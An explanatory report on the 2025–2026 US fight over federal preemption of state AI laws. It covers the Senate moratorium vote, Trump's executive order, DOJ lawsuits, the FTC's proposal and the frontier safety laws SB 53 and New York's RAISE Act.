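A Bloomberg story carried by Accounting Today, *Senate strips AI provision from tax bill*, called the proposed ban on state AI laws the top priority of major technology companies, including Microsoft and Meta, and of investors such as Andreessen Horowitz. Sacks and Michael Kratsios, another White House technology adviser, also backed it. They wanted Trump to endorse it publicly, but he never did. Vice President JD Vance said on a podcast that he could "go both ways". He did not want California's rules to control AI, but he wanted to protect Nashville's musicians from having their work stolen.

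### The Cruz–Blackburn compromise

By late June Cruz needed to limit Republican defections. Axios calculated that four Republican votes would be enough to remove the provision if every Democrat voted to remove it. Blackburn planned to offer an amendment to do so, so Cruz negotiated with her, and they reached a deal on 29 June. Axios' *Blackburn, Cruz reach AI pause deal* (2025) reported that she dropped her amendment in return for a moratorium of five years instead of ten, with exceptions for laws on children's online safety and on people's names, images and likenesses.

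The disagreement that followed was about how the exceptions worked. The earlier Senate text had exempted generally applicable laws. The new text gave examples, including laws on deceptive business practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material and the use of a person's voice or likeness. It also mentioned common law, the rules courts develop through their decisions, on matters such as negligence. But these laws could address AI only "without undue or disproportionate burden" on AI models and systems. *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*, a release from the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats, contains the full wording.

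Critics argued that the burden test cancelled the exceptions, because a law that addresses a problem caused by AI will fall mostly on AI companies, which makes its burden disproportionate almost by definition. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, applied this reasoning to Tennessee's ELVIS Act and concluded that the deal would probably not save it. They considered whether the test might apply only to common law, the last item on the list, but rejected that reading partly because they thought a comma made the test apply to every item. They also thought it would make little sense to test only common law, which is general by nature and unlikely to single out AI, when the ELVIS Act does so openly.

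The compromise may even have broadened the moratorium. The AFL-CIO objected that it would subject long-standing common law to the burden test for the first time, letting a company accused of fraud or negligence argue that the claim was too burdensome. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill* includes this statement and a complaint from Bannon and Davis about a "semi-truck sized" loophole. Cantwell claimed that states, parents and school districts would have to prove that their laws were not too burdensome, but the text did not specify who had to prove what.

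Thierer defended the deal in the R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*. In his view, the new examples merely clarified that the moratorium had never applied to general laws. He expected instead that states would disguise AI rules as general laws to get around it. This was a reasonable worry, but he did not explain what else the burden test could mean. Arnold and Bullock had the stronger argument about the text. Even if a court had eventually rejected their reading, AI companies could have tied up the protected laws in litigation for much of the five years.

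Blackburn abandoned the deal less than 24 hours after making it. She said that there were "problems with the language" and that it was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most" (quoted in Hendrix, 2025, *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*). The people she had negotiated for had turned it down. Songwriters of North America complained that the provision was still too friendly to the technology industry. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, said Blackburn and Cruz had written the new language without consulting it. Angry calls from Bannon's listeners added to the pressure, but Blackburn would have had trouble defending the deal in Tennessee even without them.

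### The vote

Cantwell and Blackburn had already worked together on the issue, holding an online discussion with the attorneys general of their two states on 18 June, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. On 30 June Cantwell and Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced an amendment to remove the AI provision. That night Blackburn offered the same amendment with Cantwell. Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, and Markey co-sponsored it. Communications Daily's *Senate Sends Reconciliation Package Back to House With 800 MHz Pipeline* (2025) reported that the amendment would also remove the $500 million.

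The Senate voted during a 27-hour "vote-a-rama", a session in which senators can force votes on one amendment after another. Cruz rose to speak at 4:04 a.m. on 1 July, the vote began at 4:09, and the Senate adopted Blackburn's amendment 99–1 at 4:24 (Senate Press Gallery, 2025).

In his speech, Cruz said that the compromise would have "passed easily" and that Trump had called it "a terrific agreement". He blamed its failure on "outside interests". The opponents he named included China, California's Governor Gavin Newsom and "radical left-wing groups" (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). He did not mention the Republican governors, attorneys general and state legislators who had written to Congress. Because he withdrew the compromise before the vote, the Senate removed the ten-year version, although some reports say it removed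 a five-year ban.

Later that day the Senate passed the budget bill 51–50, with Vance breaking the tie. The House approved it on 3 July and Trump signed it the next day. When the Associated Press asked about Sacks's defeat, the White House replied that Trump was "fully supportive" of the Senate's version.

### How many Republicans opposed the moratorium

*Senate votes 99-1 to remove AI moratorium from megabill* (Gross, 2025) reports that Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, thought the "overwhelming" vote reflected how unpopular unregulated AI was in both parties. The margin is weak evidence for that. Cruz himself voted to remove the provision, after acknowledging that "many of my colleagues would prefer not to vote on this matter" (*Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*). Once Blackburn had changed sides, the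 provision was almost certain to lose, so senators who voted to keep it would have gained nothing, and many would have publicly opposed their own governors.

Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who opposed the budget bill as a whole, was the only senator who voted to keep the ban. Two days earlier, he had announced that he would retire rather than seek re-election. He later told The Dispatch, in *GOP Lawmakers Wage Tug-of-War Over AI Regulation*, that separate state laws were like putting "a little bit of water in our gas tank" during a race with China.

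Public statements made before the vote are a better guide to what Republicans thought. Reporters from NOTUS and the Washington Examiner asked several senators about the House ban in early June, and the Congressional Record shows who later signed on to Blackburn's amendment. The table lists the senators whose views are on record.

| Republican senator | Position before the vote | Source |
|---|---|---|
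| Josh Hawley (Missouri) | Hoped to "kill it in the Senate" | NOTUS |
| Ron Johnson (Wisconsin) | Thought the budget bill should not restrict states' power to regulate AI | Washington Examiner |
| Susan Collins (Maine) | Co-sponsored the amendment to remove it | Communications Daily |
| Lisa Murkowski (Alaska) | Co-sponsored the amendment to remove it | Congressional Record |
| Marsha Blackburn (Tennessee) | Opposed it, accepted a compromise, then led the effort to remove it | Andrews |
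| Rand Paul (Kentucky) | Disliked it but doubted that it would change | Washington Examiner |
| Rick Scott (Florida) | Would not commit himself, but "likes states' rights" | Spiegelstuff |
| John Kennedy (Louisiana) | Was still listening to both sides | Washington Examiner |
| Mike Rounds (South Dakota) | Supported it | NOTUS |
| Bernie Moreno (Ohio) | Supported it | NOTUS |

Hawley, Johnson, Collins and Murkowski were the firmest Republican opponents of the moratorium. Including Blackburn and Paul, who were less firm, an estimated six of the 53 Republican senators opposed it before the deal collapsed. The true number may be higher, because most said little in public and some may have kept quiet to avoid a fight with the White House. Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming, for example, told Semafor in December 2025 that Congress should set minimum rules and let states go further. But there is no evidence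 on record that close to half of Senate Republicans opposed the moratorium before the deal collapsed.

Six Republicans were enough, since the united Democrats needed only four. These numbers are also a reason to doubt Cruz's claim that the compromise would have passed easily. Even without Blackburn and Paul, the other four Republicans could have joined the Democrats to remove it. But Collins and Murkowski signed on to Blackburn's amendment only after the deal had failed, and either might have accepted the compromise, so the vote would probably have been close.

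Several Republicans who voted to remove the moratorium still wanted Congress to override the states. Rounds told The Dispatch in July that a single national policy would be better for everyone if the different sides agreed on it in advance. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, did not rule out preemption either. He told Bloomberg that freezing state laws "without a serious replacement" was a "political nonstarter". Cruz told reporters that the moratorium would "absolutely" return, and Inside Privacy quoted Guthrie as saying, "We're still gonna work it."

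## The defence bill and the executive order of December 2025

Cruz and Guthrie had promised another attempt to override state AI laws, and it came within five months. In November 2025 Steve Scalise of Louisiana, the House majority leader, tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill. Republican leaders dropped the idea in early December. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order with the same aim. The order did not need a vote in Congress, but it could not override state laws by itself, as a clause in the defence bill would have done.

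### Preemption in the defence bill

Using the defence bill solved the problem that had occupied Cruz for much of June. The defence bill is ordinary legislation, so the Byrd Rule doesn't apply to it, and Scalise didn't need to present a ban on state laws as a condition of spending. But the bill could be filibustered, so Senate Republicans would have needed at least seven votes from outside their party.

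Trump had stayed out of the argument in the summer. Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* reports that this time he publicly backed a ban, and that the White House then floated an executive order that would target the states without Congress. The leaked draft, whose broadband section longform.social reposted, would have cut off broadband money "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law" for states with AI laws the administration disliked. The order Trump signed in December contains the same phrase.

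The coalition also campaigned in public. David Sacks warned on 24 November that a "reversal" on AI investment could cause a recession, Weigel reported. The non-profit arm of Leading the Future ran 30-second advertisements to persuade policymakers that Congress should set AI standards to protect children, jobs and intellectual property. The super PAC's allies were now using the populists' own concerns to argue for a national law.

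Few of the populists were persuaded. Josh Hawley and Ron DeSantis both opposed the attempt. Marjorie Taylor Greene, who was about to leave Congress, wrote that states "must retain the right to regulate and make laws on AI". She had overlooked the House moratorium in May, but this time she objected early.

State attorneys general also wrote to Congress again. Weaver and Cease, in *2025's Most Notable State AG Activity By The Numbers*, count 36 signatories from both parties, slightly fewer than the 40 who wrote in May. The attorneys general called AI a "transformative technology" but warned of its risks to "the most vulnerable among us, our children".

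Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, said that people wanted AI but also wanted protection from abuse, and that the AI industry "controls this White House". Democrats who shared this view had little reason to supply seven votes, and Republican leaders could not offer them much in return because the White House had not yet proposed a federal standard to replace the state laws.

That arithmetic is probably the main reason the leaders gave up. Keeping the provision would have put the whole defence bill at risk over an unrelated dispute, in which some of their own members sided with the Democrats. Scalise said they would look for another bill to attach it to. The provision never came to a vote, so there is no count of how many Republicans would have supported it. Axios described its removal as a significant loss for the White House, which had applied intense pressure.

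### The order's instructions

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), opens with Trump's reasons for issuing it. He repeated the coalition's complaints about fifty sets of rules and about states regulating beyond their borders. He also accused states of making companies build "ideological bias" into their models. He singled out only one law, Colorado's AI Act, which he said might force models to produce false results to avoid different outcomes for protected groups.

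He presented the order as a stopgap until Congress set a "minimally burdensome" national standard. The table lists the tasks he assigned.

| Section | Who had to act | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Attorney General | Set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court | 30 days |
| 4 | Commerce Department | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | 90 days |
| 5(a) | Commerce Department | Make states on the list ineligible for leftover broadband money | 90 days |
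| 5(b) | All agencies | Consider similar conditions on their discretionary grants | None |
| 6 | Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Consider a federal reporting standard for AI models that would override state ones | 90 days after the list |
| 7 | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state AI laws | 90 days |
| 8 | White House advisers | Recommend a law to Congress that would preempt state AI laws | None |

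Much of this depended on the Commerce Department's list. It would determine which states lost broadband money and identify laws for possible challenges by the task force. The FCC's deadline would also depend on when the list came out.

Trump required the list to include laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs", as he believed Colorado's act did. The department also had to list laws that might violate the Constitution, particularly the First Amendment, by compelling developers to disclose or report information. Such duties are central to frontier safety laws, so this clause was the part of the order most likely to affect California's and New York's laws. S&P Global's *Companies face compliance limbo as Trump administration targets state AI laws* (2026) mentions a letter in which two House Republicans, Gabe Evans of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York, asked for the RAISE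 Act to be listed.

The grant conditions revived Cruz's idea from the summer with far more money behind it. Cruz had ended up with only $500 million to bargain with, while Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026) puts the unspent part of the broadband programme at roughly $21 billion. The administration said it had saved this money by favouring the cheapest technology over fibre-optic cable. For other grants, a state that already had a conflicting AI law might have to sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while the grant lasted.

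In the last section of the order, Trump stated that he did not intend it to create rights that anyone could enforce in court. AI companies might have been able to enforce the July moratorium themselves, but they could not enforce the order.

### What the populists obtained

In the week of the signing, populists in Trump's movement pitched two alternative drafts of the order to the White House, in what Axios described as a failed last-minute bid to shape it. Steve Bannon blamed Sacks rather than Trump, telling Axios that Sacks had "face-planted twice" in Congress and was now misleading the president about preemption.

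The populists still got some of what they wanted. The order calls for a national framework that protects children, prevents censorship, respects copyright and safeguards communities, which closely matches the "four Cs" that Mike Davis and Marsha Blackburn were demanding. When Trump signed the order, Sacks also said the administration would oppose only the most burdensome state laws and would leave child-safety rules alone.

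Section 8 of the order contains an exemption to that effect, but a narrow one. It told Sacks and Michael Kratsios to draft the recommendation to Congress, and it barred them from proposing to override lawful state rules on:

- child safety;
- data centres and computing infrastructure, apart from general reforms to permits;
- a state government's own purchase and use of AI;
- other topics, to be decided later.

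None of these exemptions applies to the lawsuits, the list or the grant conditions. The law firm ZwillGen therefore overstated the exemption for child safety when it told clients in *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) that the order carves it out of "federal preemption efforts". The populists had won a promise about a law that Congress might pass, and the agencies remained free to challenge any state law in the meantime.

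### Defenders and critics of the order

At the signing, Trump said that either the United States or China would win the AI race, and that companies could not compete if they needed "50 different approvals from 50 different states". This was inaccurate, because state AI laws seldom require approval. His staff secretary, Will Scharf, warned that state regulation "could cripple the industry". The White House fact sheet, summarised in HSToday's *White House Issues Executive Order to Establish National Framework*, repeated the figure of more than 1,000 state AI bills.

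A better defence of the order is that it left the final decision to the courts. If a state law is unconstitutional, somebody has to challenge it, and the federal government can afford a lawsuit that a start-up may not be able to. The order was also narrower than the House moratorium, which would have blocked state laws whether or not anyone could show they did harm.

The critics worried less about the courts than about the threats that would come before any ruling. A state might give up a lawful rule because it could not risk losing a grant or did not want to fight the Justice Department. Axios reported that some conservatives and Republican governors considered the approach too broad and a giveaway to AI companies at the expense of states' rights. Trump claimed "great Republican support" and "probably" some Democratic support, although the effort had already been defeated twice in Congress.

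Ed Markey, who had fought the moratorium in the summer, tried to cut off the order's funding. Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026) reports that six days after Trump signed the order, Markey introduced the States' Right to Regulate AI Act, which would bar using federal funds to comply with it. He also filed the bill as an amendment to a spending package. To become law, it would have needed Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber.

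### Lawsuits in Colorado and Minnesota

Attorney General Pam Bondi created the AI Litigation Task Force on 9 January 2026, a day before the deadline. Her memo, which CBS News describes in *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*, repeated the order's claims that state rules are excessive and that some unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. The Institute for Law & AI noted that the task force could also use any other legal basis the department "can come up with". It needed that flexibility because the Supreme Court's decision in the pork case had made commerce arguments difficult, and state laws had few federal AI rules to conflict with.

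In its first big case, the Justice Department joined a lawsuit that Elon Musk's company xAI had filed on 9 April to block Colorado's AI Act, which was due to take effect on 30 June. xAI's main argument was that an AI model is a form of expression and the First Amendment protects it (LexisNexis, 2026). The company also complained that the act was vague, regulated businesses outside Colorado and violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

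On 24 April the Justice Department asked to join the suit, as Bloomberg Government reported in *DOJ Joins Musk's xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026). The department focused on equal protection, arguing that companies could prevent algorithmic discrimination only by taking race, sex or religion into account, and that doing so is itself discrimination. Its complaint, quoted in KUNC's *Justice Department joins Elon Musk's xAI* (2026), added that the paperwork would burden small businesses and start-ups most. Sacks posted that AI models "should not be required to alter truthful output to comply with DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

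The equal protection argument depends on the assumption that a company cannot treat one group fairly without treating another unfairly. That may be true in some cases, but a lender could also comply by dropping a factor that disadvantaged one group and had little to do with whether borrowers repaid their loans. The argument would not work against frontier safety laws, because they do not concern the treatment of different groups.

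It is also unclear whether the new task force was behind the intervention. The Justice Department did not immediately tell reporters whether the case was part of the task force's work, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

Colorado changed course before any judge had ruled on the act. Jenner & Block reported that the state agreed not to enforce it against xAI until the court decided whether to block it. In May the legislature replaced the act. Westword says the new law focuses on technology that leads to "consequential decisions" about consumers. No later ruling in the case is on record.

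In Minnesota the department supported xAI against a very different kind of law, a ban on using AI to make sexual images of real people from ordinary photographs ("nudification"). The bill passed both chambers almost unanimously, and xAI sued on 29 July, three days before the law took effect. A federal judge refused to block it. In August the department filed a "statement of interest", which lets the federal government comment on a case without becoming a party. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that the filing relied on Trump's December order.

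The department objected that Minnesota's definition of an intimate body part was broader than the federal one and could cover an AI-generated picture of "a shirtless man in a swimming pool". This was a reasonable criticism of the drafting. The department also warned states against measures that "hinder American national and economic security", but that concern is harder to connect with a ban on fake nudes.

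The next day Keith Ellison, Minnesota's attorney general, asked the court to dismiss the suit. He pointed to the record of xAI's chatbot, Grok. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had generated about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, roughly 23,000 of them of children. The law also protects adults, so the filing did not plainly break Sacks's promise to leave child-safety rules alone. But it would have been hard to defend to the social conservatives who had asked for that promise.

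A third case is more relevant to frontier safety laws. In December 2025 xAI sued to block AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data. A district court refused to suspend the law, and xAI's appeal was still pending in May 2026, according to Jenner & Block. If the appeal court decides that compulsory disclosure violates a developer's freedom of speech, companies could try the same argument against laws that require them to publish safety plans.

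In November 2026 the Justice Department merged the unit that sues states into a larger Super Intelligence Task Force, named after the administration's new term for AI, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US Justice Department sets up AI task force*. Bondi had set up the unit ten months earlier with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state laws. The new task force also coordinates the department's other criminal and civil cases involving AI, including prosecutions for its misuse, according to Dille (2026) in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*.

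### The missing list and the broadband money

The Commerce Department's list was due on 11 March 2026. Six weeks later, *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (Axios, 2026) reported that neither the list nor the broadband conditions had appeared. A White House official promised more progress in the coming weeks and months. Matthew Ferraro, a lawyer at Crowell & Moring, told Axios that the administration was "still very much trying to find its footing" on AI regulation. Meanwhile, White House staff were calling legislators in Republican states about individual bills. The list was still unpublished in May, according to Jenner & Block, and there is no record of its publication since.

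The delay may have had partly legal causes. The law Congress passed in 2021 to create the broadband programme does not mention state AI rules, and the Supreme Court requires conditions on federal grants to be clear and related to the grant's purpose. This is probably why Trump told the department to describe how differing state AI laws could undermine broadband projects. Without such a link, a state that lost its money would have a strong case in court. Even with one, it could argue that only Congress could add the condition.

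Even before the order, states were unsure whether they could use the leftover money. Members of Congress asked for guidance in August 2025. On 2 December the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency in charge of the programme, said it assumed that states "will get to use their BEAD savings", though nothing was final. Members of the US Senate (2025) quoted the remark in a letter to the agency two weeks later. By then Trump had signed the order, which made some states' shares depend on a list that had not yet been published.

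The guidance was repeatedly delayed. In March the NTIA postponed it to review comments, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). In June members of the US House of Representatives (2026) complained that their letter of the previous August had gone unanswered. Arielle Roth, who heads the agency, then told a House subcommittee to expect guidance "this summer", according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026).

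On 3 September the NTIA finally released part of a plan. It would spend some of the $21 billion on connecting homes and businesses that earlier rounds had missed, and it left other uses to later guidance. The next day the agency said that guidance was not coming right away (Neenan 2026, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*). States were still waiting at the end of the month (Keith 2026, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*).

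There is therefore no record of a state losing broadband money because of an AI law. The administration instead held back the leftover funds from every state, including those with no significant AI laws. Republicans from rural states disliked this too. Deb Fischer of Nebraska, Jerry Moran of Kansas and Susan Collins of Maine had asked in March for another round of construction, and Fischer also wanted to spend some of the money on farm technology. The administration could have punished a few states over AI more easily if it had first paid the others.

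California, which already had a frontier safety law, accepted its main broadband grant in the autumn. The state disputed some federal conditions, but Neenan (2026) reports in *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* that these concerned two telecoms rules. One was net neutrality, which stops internet providers from favouring some traffic over the rest. The other requires a phone company to serve customers whom no other company will serve.

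### The FTC's theory of "truthful outputs"

The FTC also missed the March deadline. In April its spokesman told Axios that the statement would come out "very soon". The agency released a nine-page proposal on 1 July after its commissioners approved it 2–0, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026).

The proposal starts from Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The agency reasoned that AI companies lead customers to expect the best output their technology can produce, so a company deceives them if it secretly steers its system towards another goal, such as an ideological one. If a state law forces a company to do this, obeying it means violating federal law. The FTC concluded that such a law is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a ...".

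The FTC's main example was again Colorado. The state legislature had already replaced its original act under federal pressure, but the FTC argued that the revised version would put companies in the same position, according to Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy*.

The FTC's own proposal weakens the theory. Towards the end, the agency suggested that a company could comply with both laws by telling users, clearly and persistently, that its system puts state law ahead of accuracy. The law firm Steptoe highlights this option in *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*. If such a notice prevents deception, a company can obey both Colorado and the FTC, and most of the conflict disappears.

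Some of the strongest criticism came from people usually wary of regulation. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that favours free markets, told the FTC that it knew of no state AI law that made it impossible to obey both that law and the FTC Act. It added that courts had never read the act as leaving states no room to protect consumers, and it called the discussion of preemption too vague to be useful.

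A group of State Attorneys General (2026) agreed with the FTC that consumers rely on what AI companies promise, and that the law can hold companies to those promises. But they thought the agency had misunderstood how developers make AI systems and had made legal errors.

Even a final policy statement would not bind the courts, because it tells companies how the agency reads the law, and a judge can read the law differently. The comment period closed on 31 July, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), and no final version is on record. The proposal has little bearing on frontier safety laws, because testing a model for dangerous abilities or reporting an accident does not require a company to make the model's answers less truthful.

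A federal reporting standard from the FCC would overlap much more with those laws. But the FCC mainly regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, so AI developers could question its authority over them. The FCC also had no deadline until the Commerce Department published its list.

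## The safety laws that passed in California and New York

Gavin Newsom signed California's frontier safety law, SB 53, in September 2025. Kathy Hochul, New York's Democratic governor, signed the RAISE Act on 19 December, eight days after Trump's order against state AI laws. Both laws are much weaker than SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024.

### SB 1047 and Newsom's veto

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of over $100 million, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). Before training such a model, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down completely. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause "critical harm", such as mass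 casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

SB 1047 would also have required developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2026 and created a Board of Frontier Models to approve the state's regulations. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or up to 30% for a repeat violation. For a model just above the cost threshold, the maximum penalties would have been about $10 million and $30 million.

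The state Assembly passed SB 1047 on 28 August 2024, but the Chamber of Commerce and other organisations urged Newsom to veto it, as Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reported. Most of Silicon Valley and several leading Democrats also opposed it, according to SiliconANGLE's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom shoots down divisive AI safety bill SB 1047* (2024). Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, giving the coalition its first large win in a state. California Chamber of Commerce president Jennifer Barrera thanked him and said the bill "would have stifled AI innovation" (CalChamber).

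Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to the bill's scope. He argued that regulating only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone used it in a risky setting. But he wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that a California-only approach might be justified if it rested on evidence, "especially absent federal action by Congress".

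SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and places its main duties only on companies with large revenues, so his objection to the size threshold does not explain why he signed it. SB 53 differed from the earlier bill far more in the burden it placed on developers than in the models it covered.

### What SB 53 requires

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend a policy on frontier models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment. Their final report, published in June 2025, emphasised transparency and incident reporting. The group compared AI companies to the tobacco industry, which had hidden its research on the dangers of smoking, and argued that policymakers needed to know what developers knew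 about their models' risks.

Wiener's second bill, SB 53, adopted some of these recommendations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, calls the bill's approach "very light-touch". The law distinguishes "frontier developers", who have trained or begun to train a model above the computing threshold, from "large frontier developers", who also had revenues of more than $500 million in the previous year.

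A large developer's main duty is to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework." The framework describes how the company tests for and reduces catastrophic risks, whether it uses outside evaluators, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps create a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

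When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments. Smaller frontier developers need to publish only basic facts, such as the model's intended uses. Since some of the most serious risks may appear before release, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular, confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

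A frontier developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but only from large developers, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but they do not face this penalty.

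The whistleblower rules apply to frontier developers of any size. They protect employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, but only if those employees are responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. If a covered employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. An engineer with no safety duties is not covered by these rules, though California's general whistleblower law still applies.

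Under SB 53, a developer can be fined for failing to follow its own safety framework, but the law sets no safety standard that every framework must meet. A precise promise therefore creates more legal risk than a vague one. This may give companies a reason to promise less, although the public could criticize a vague framework.

### New York's changes to the RAISE Act

Andrew Gounardes, a Democratic state senator, introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025. The first version, published by the New York State Senate, included annual independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. Legislators removed both before passing the bill in June. Gounardes (2025), in *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, compared the safeguards the bill required to seat belts and airbags. Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the Assembly, later became a target of the coalition's campaign spending.

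The version they passed was still closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) kept the ban on releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers also had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Penalties could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

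This version placed duties only on "large developers", which had to have spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. Few start-ups spend that much, so the risk to them was smaller than Perault and Ramaswamy had suggested. They had warned that it could burden start-ups because it covered models made by distillation.

Hochul objected that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. This was a fair criticism of the release ban, since a company could not know in advance which risks a court would consider unreasonable. But courts apply similar standards of reasonableness in negligence cases, and the legislature could have defined "unreasonable" instead of dropping the ban.

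Hochul signed the bill in December after legislators agreed to amend it. The technology industry had pressed for changes, according to Andrews in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The amendment replaced nearly the whole act with text modelled on SB 53. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

New York copied only part of California's law. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* keeps the 72-hour deadline and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to carry out the law. Large developers must file a statement with the office, identify their main owners and pay its running costs. The office can also write regulations, so it may be able to strengthen some reporting duties without another legislative vote. The act has no whistleblower section.

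The table compares the four versions.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | RAISE Act as passed (June 2025) | RAISE Act as amended (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main developers covered | Those training models with over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing | Those training models with over 10²⁶ operations and earning over $500 million a year | Those that had spent over $100 million training frontier models | Same as SB 53 |
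| Published documents | Safety protocol and audit report | Safety framework and reports on new models | Safety protocol | Safety framework and reports on new models |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Required shutdown capability | Yes | No | No | No |
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2026 | No | No | No |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
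| Maximum penalty | 10% of training cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees with safety duties | None | None |

Legislators weakened SB 53 before passing it. The Assembly committee lists changes they made "to address opposition concerns". They removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and took contractors out of the whistleblower rules. They also removed the attorney general's power to update the definition of a covered developer. Instead, the Department of Technology will recommend changes each year, and the legislature will decide whether to adopt them.

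### Why the opposition failed to stop the laws

Democrats controlled both legislatures, so the coalition could not rely on Republican votes to defeat the bills. The California Senate approved the final version of SB 53 by 29 votes to 8 (LegiScan's *CA SB53*, 2025). New York's Senate passed the RAISE amendment by 58 votes to 1 (AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*, 2026), and the original RAISE bill had a Republican co-sponsor, Tony Palumbo. Democratic majorities only partly explain the outcome, because California's legislature had also passed SB 1047, but the governor was willing to sign only the 2025 bill.

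The expert report made that easier for Newsom. He had asked for evidence-based policy, and Wiener could now present his bill as applying the governor's own report. Vetoing it would have meant rejecting much of the advice Newsom had commissioned.

The industry was also divided. Anthropic supported SB 53, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce and two other technology associations, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, opposed it unless legislators made further changes. The committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to respond to the latest amendments. With Anthropic's support, legislators could point to a frontier developer willing to accept the rules, which made it harder to argue that the rules would cripple the industry.

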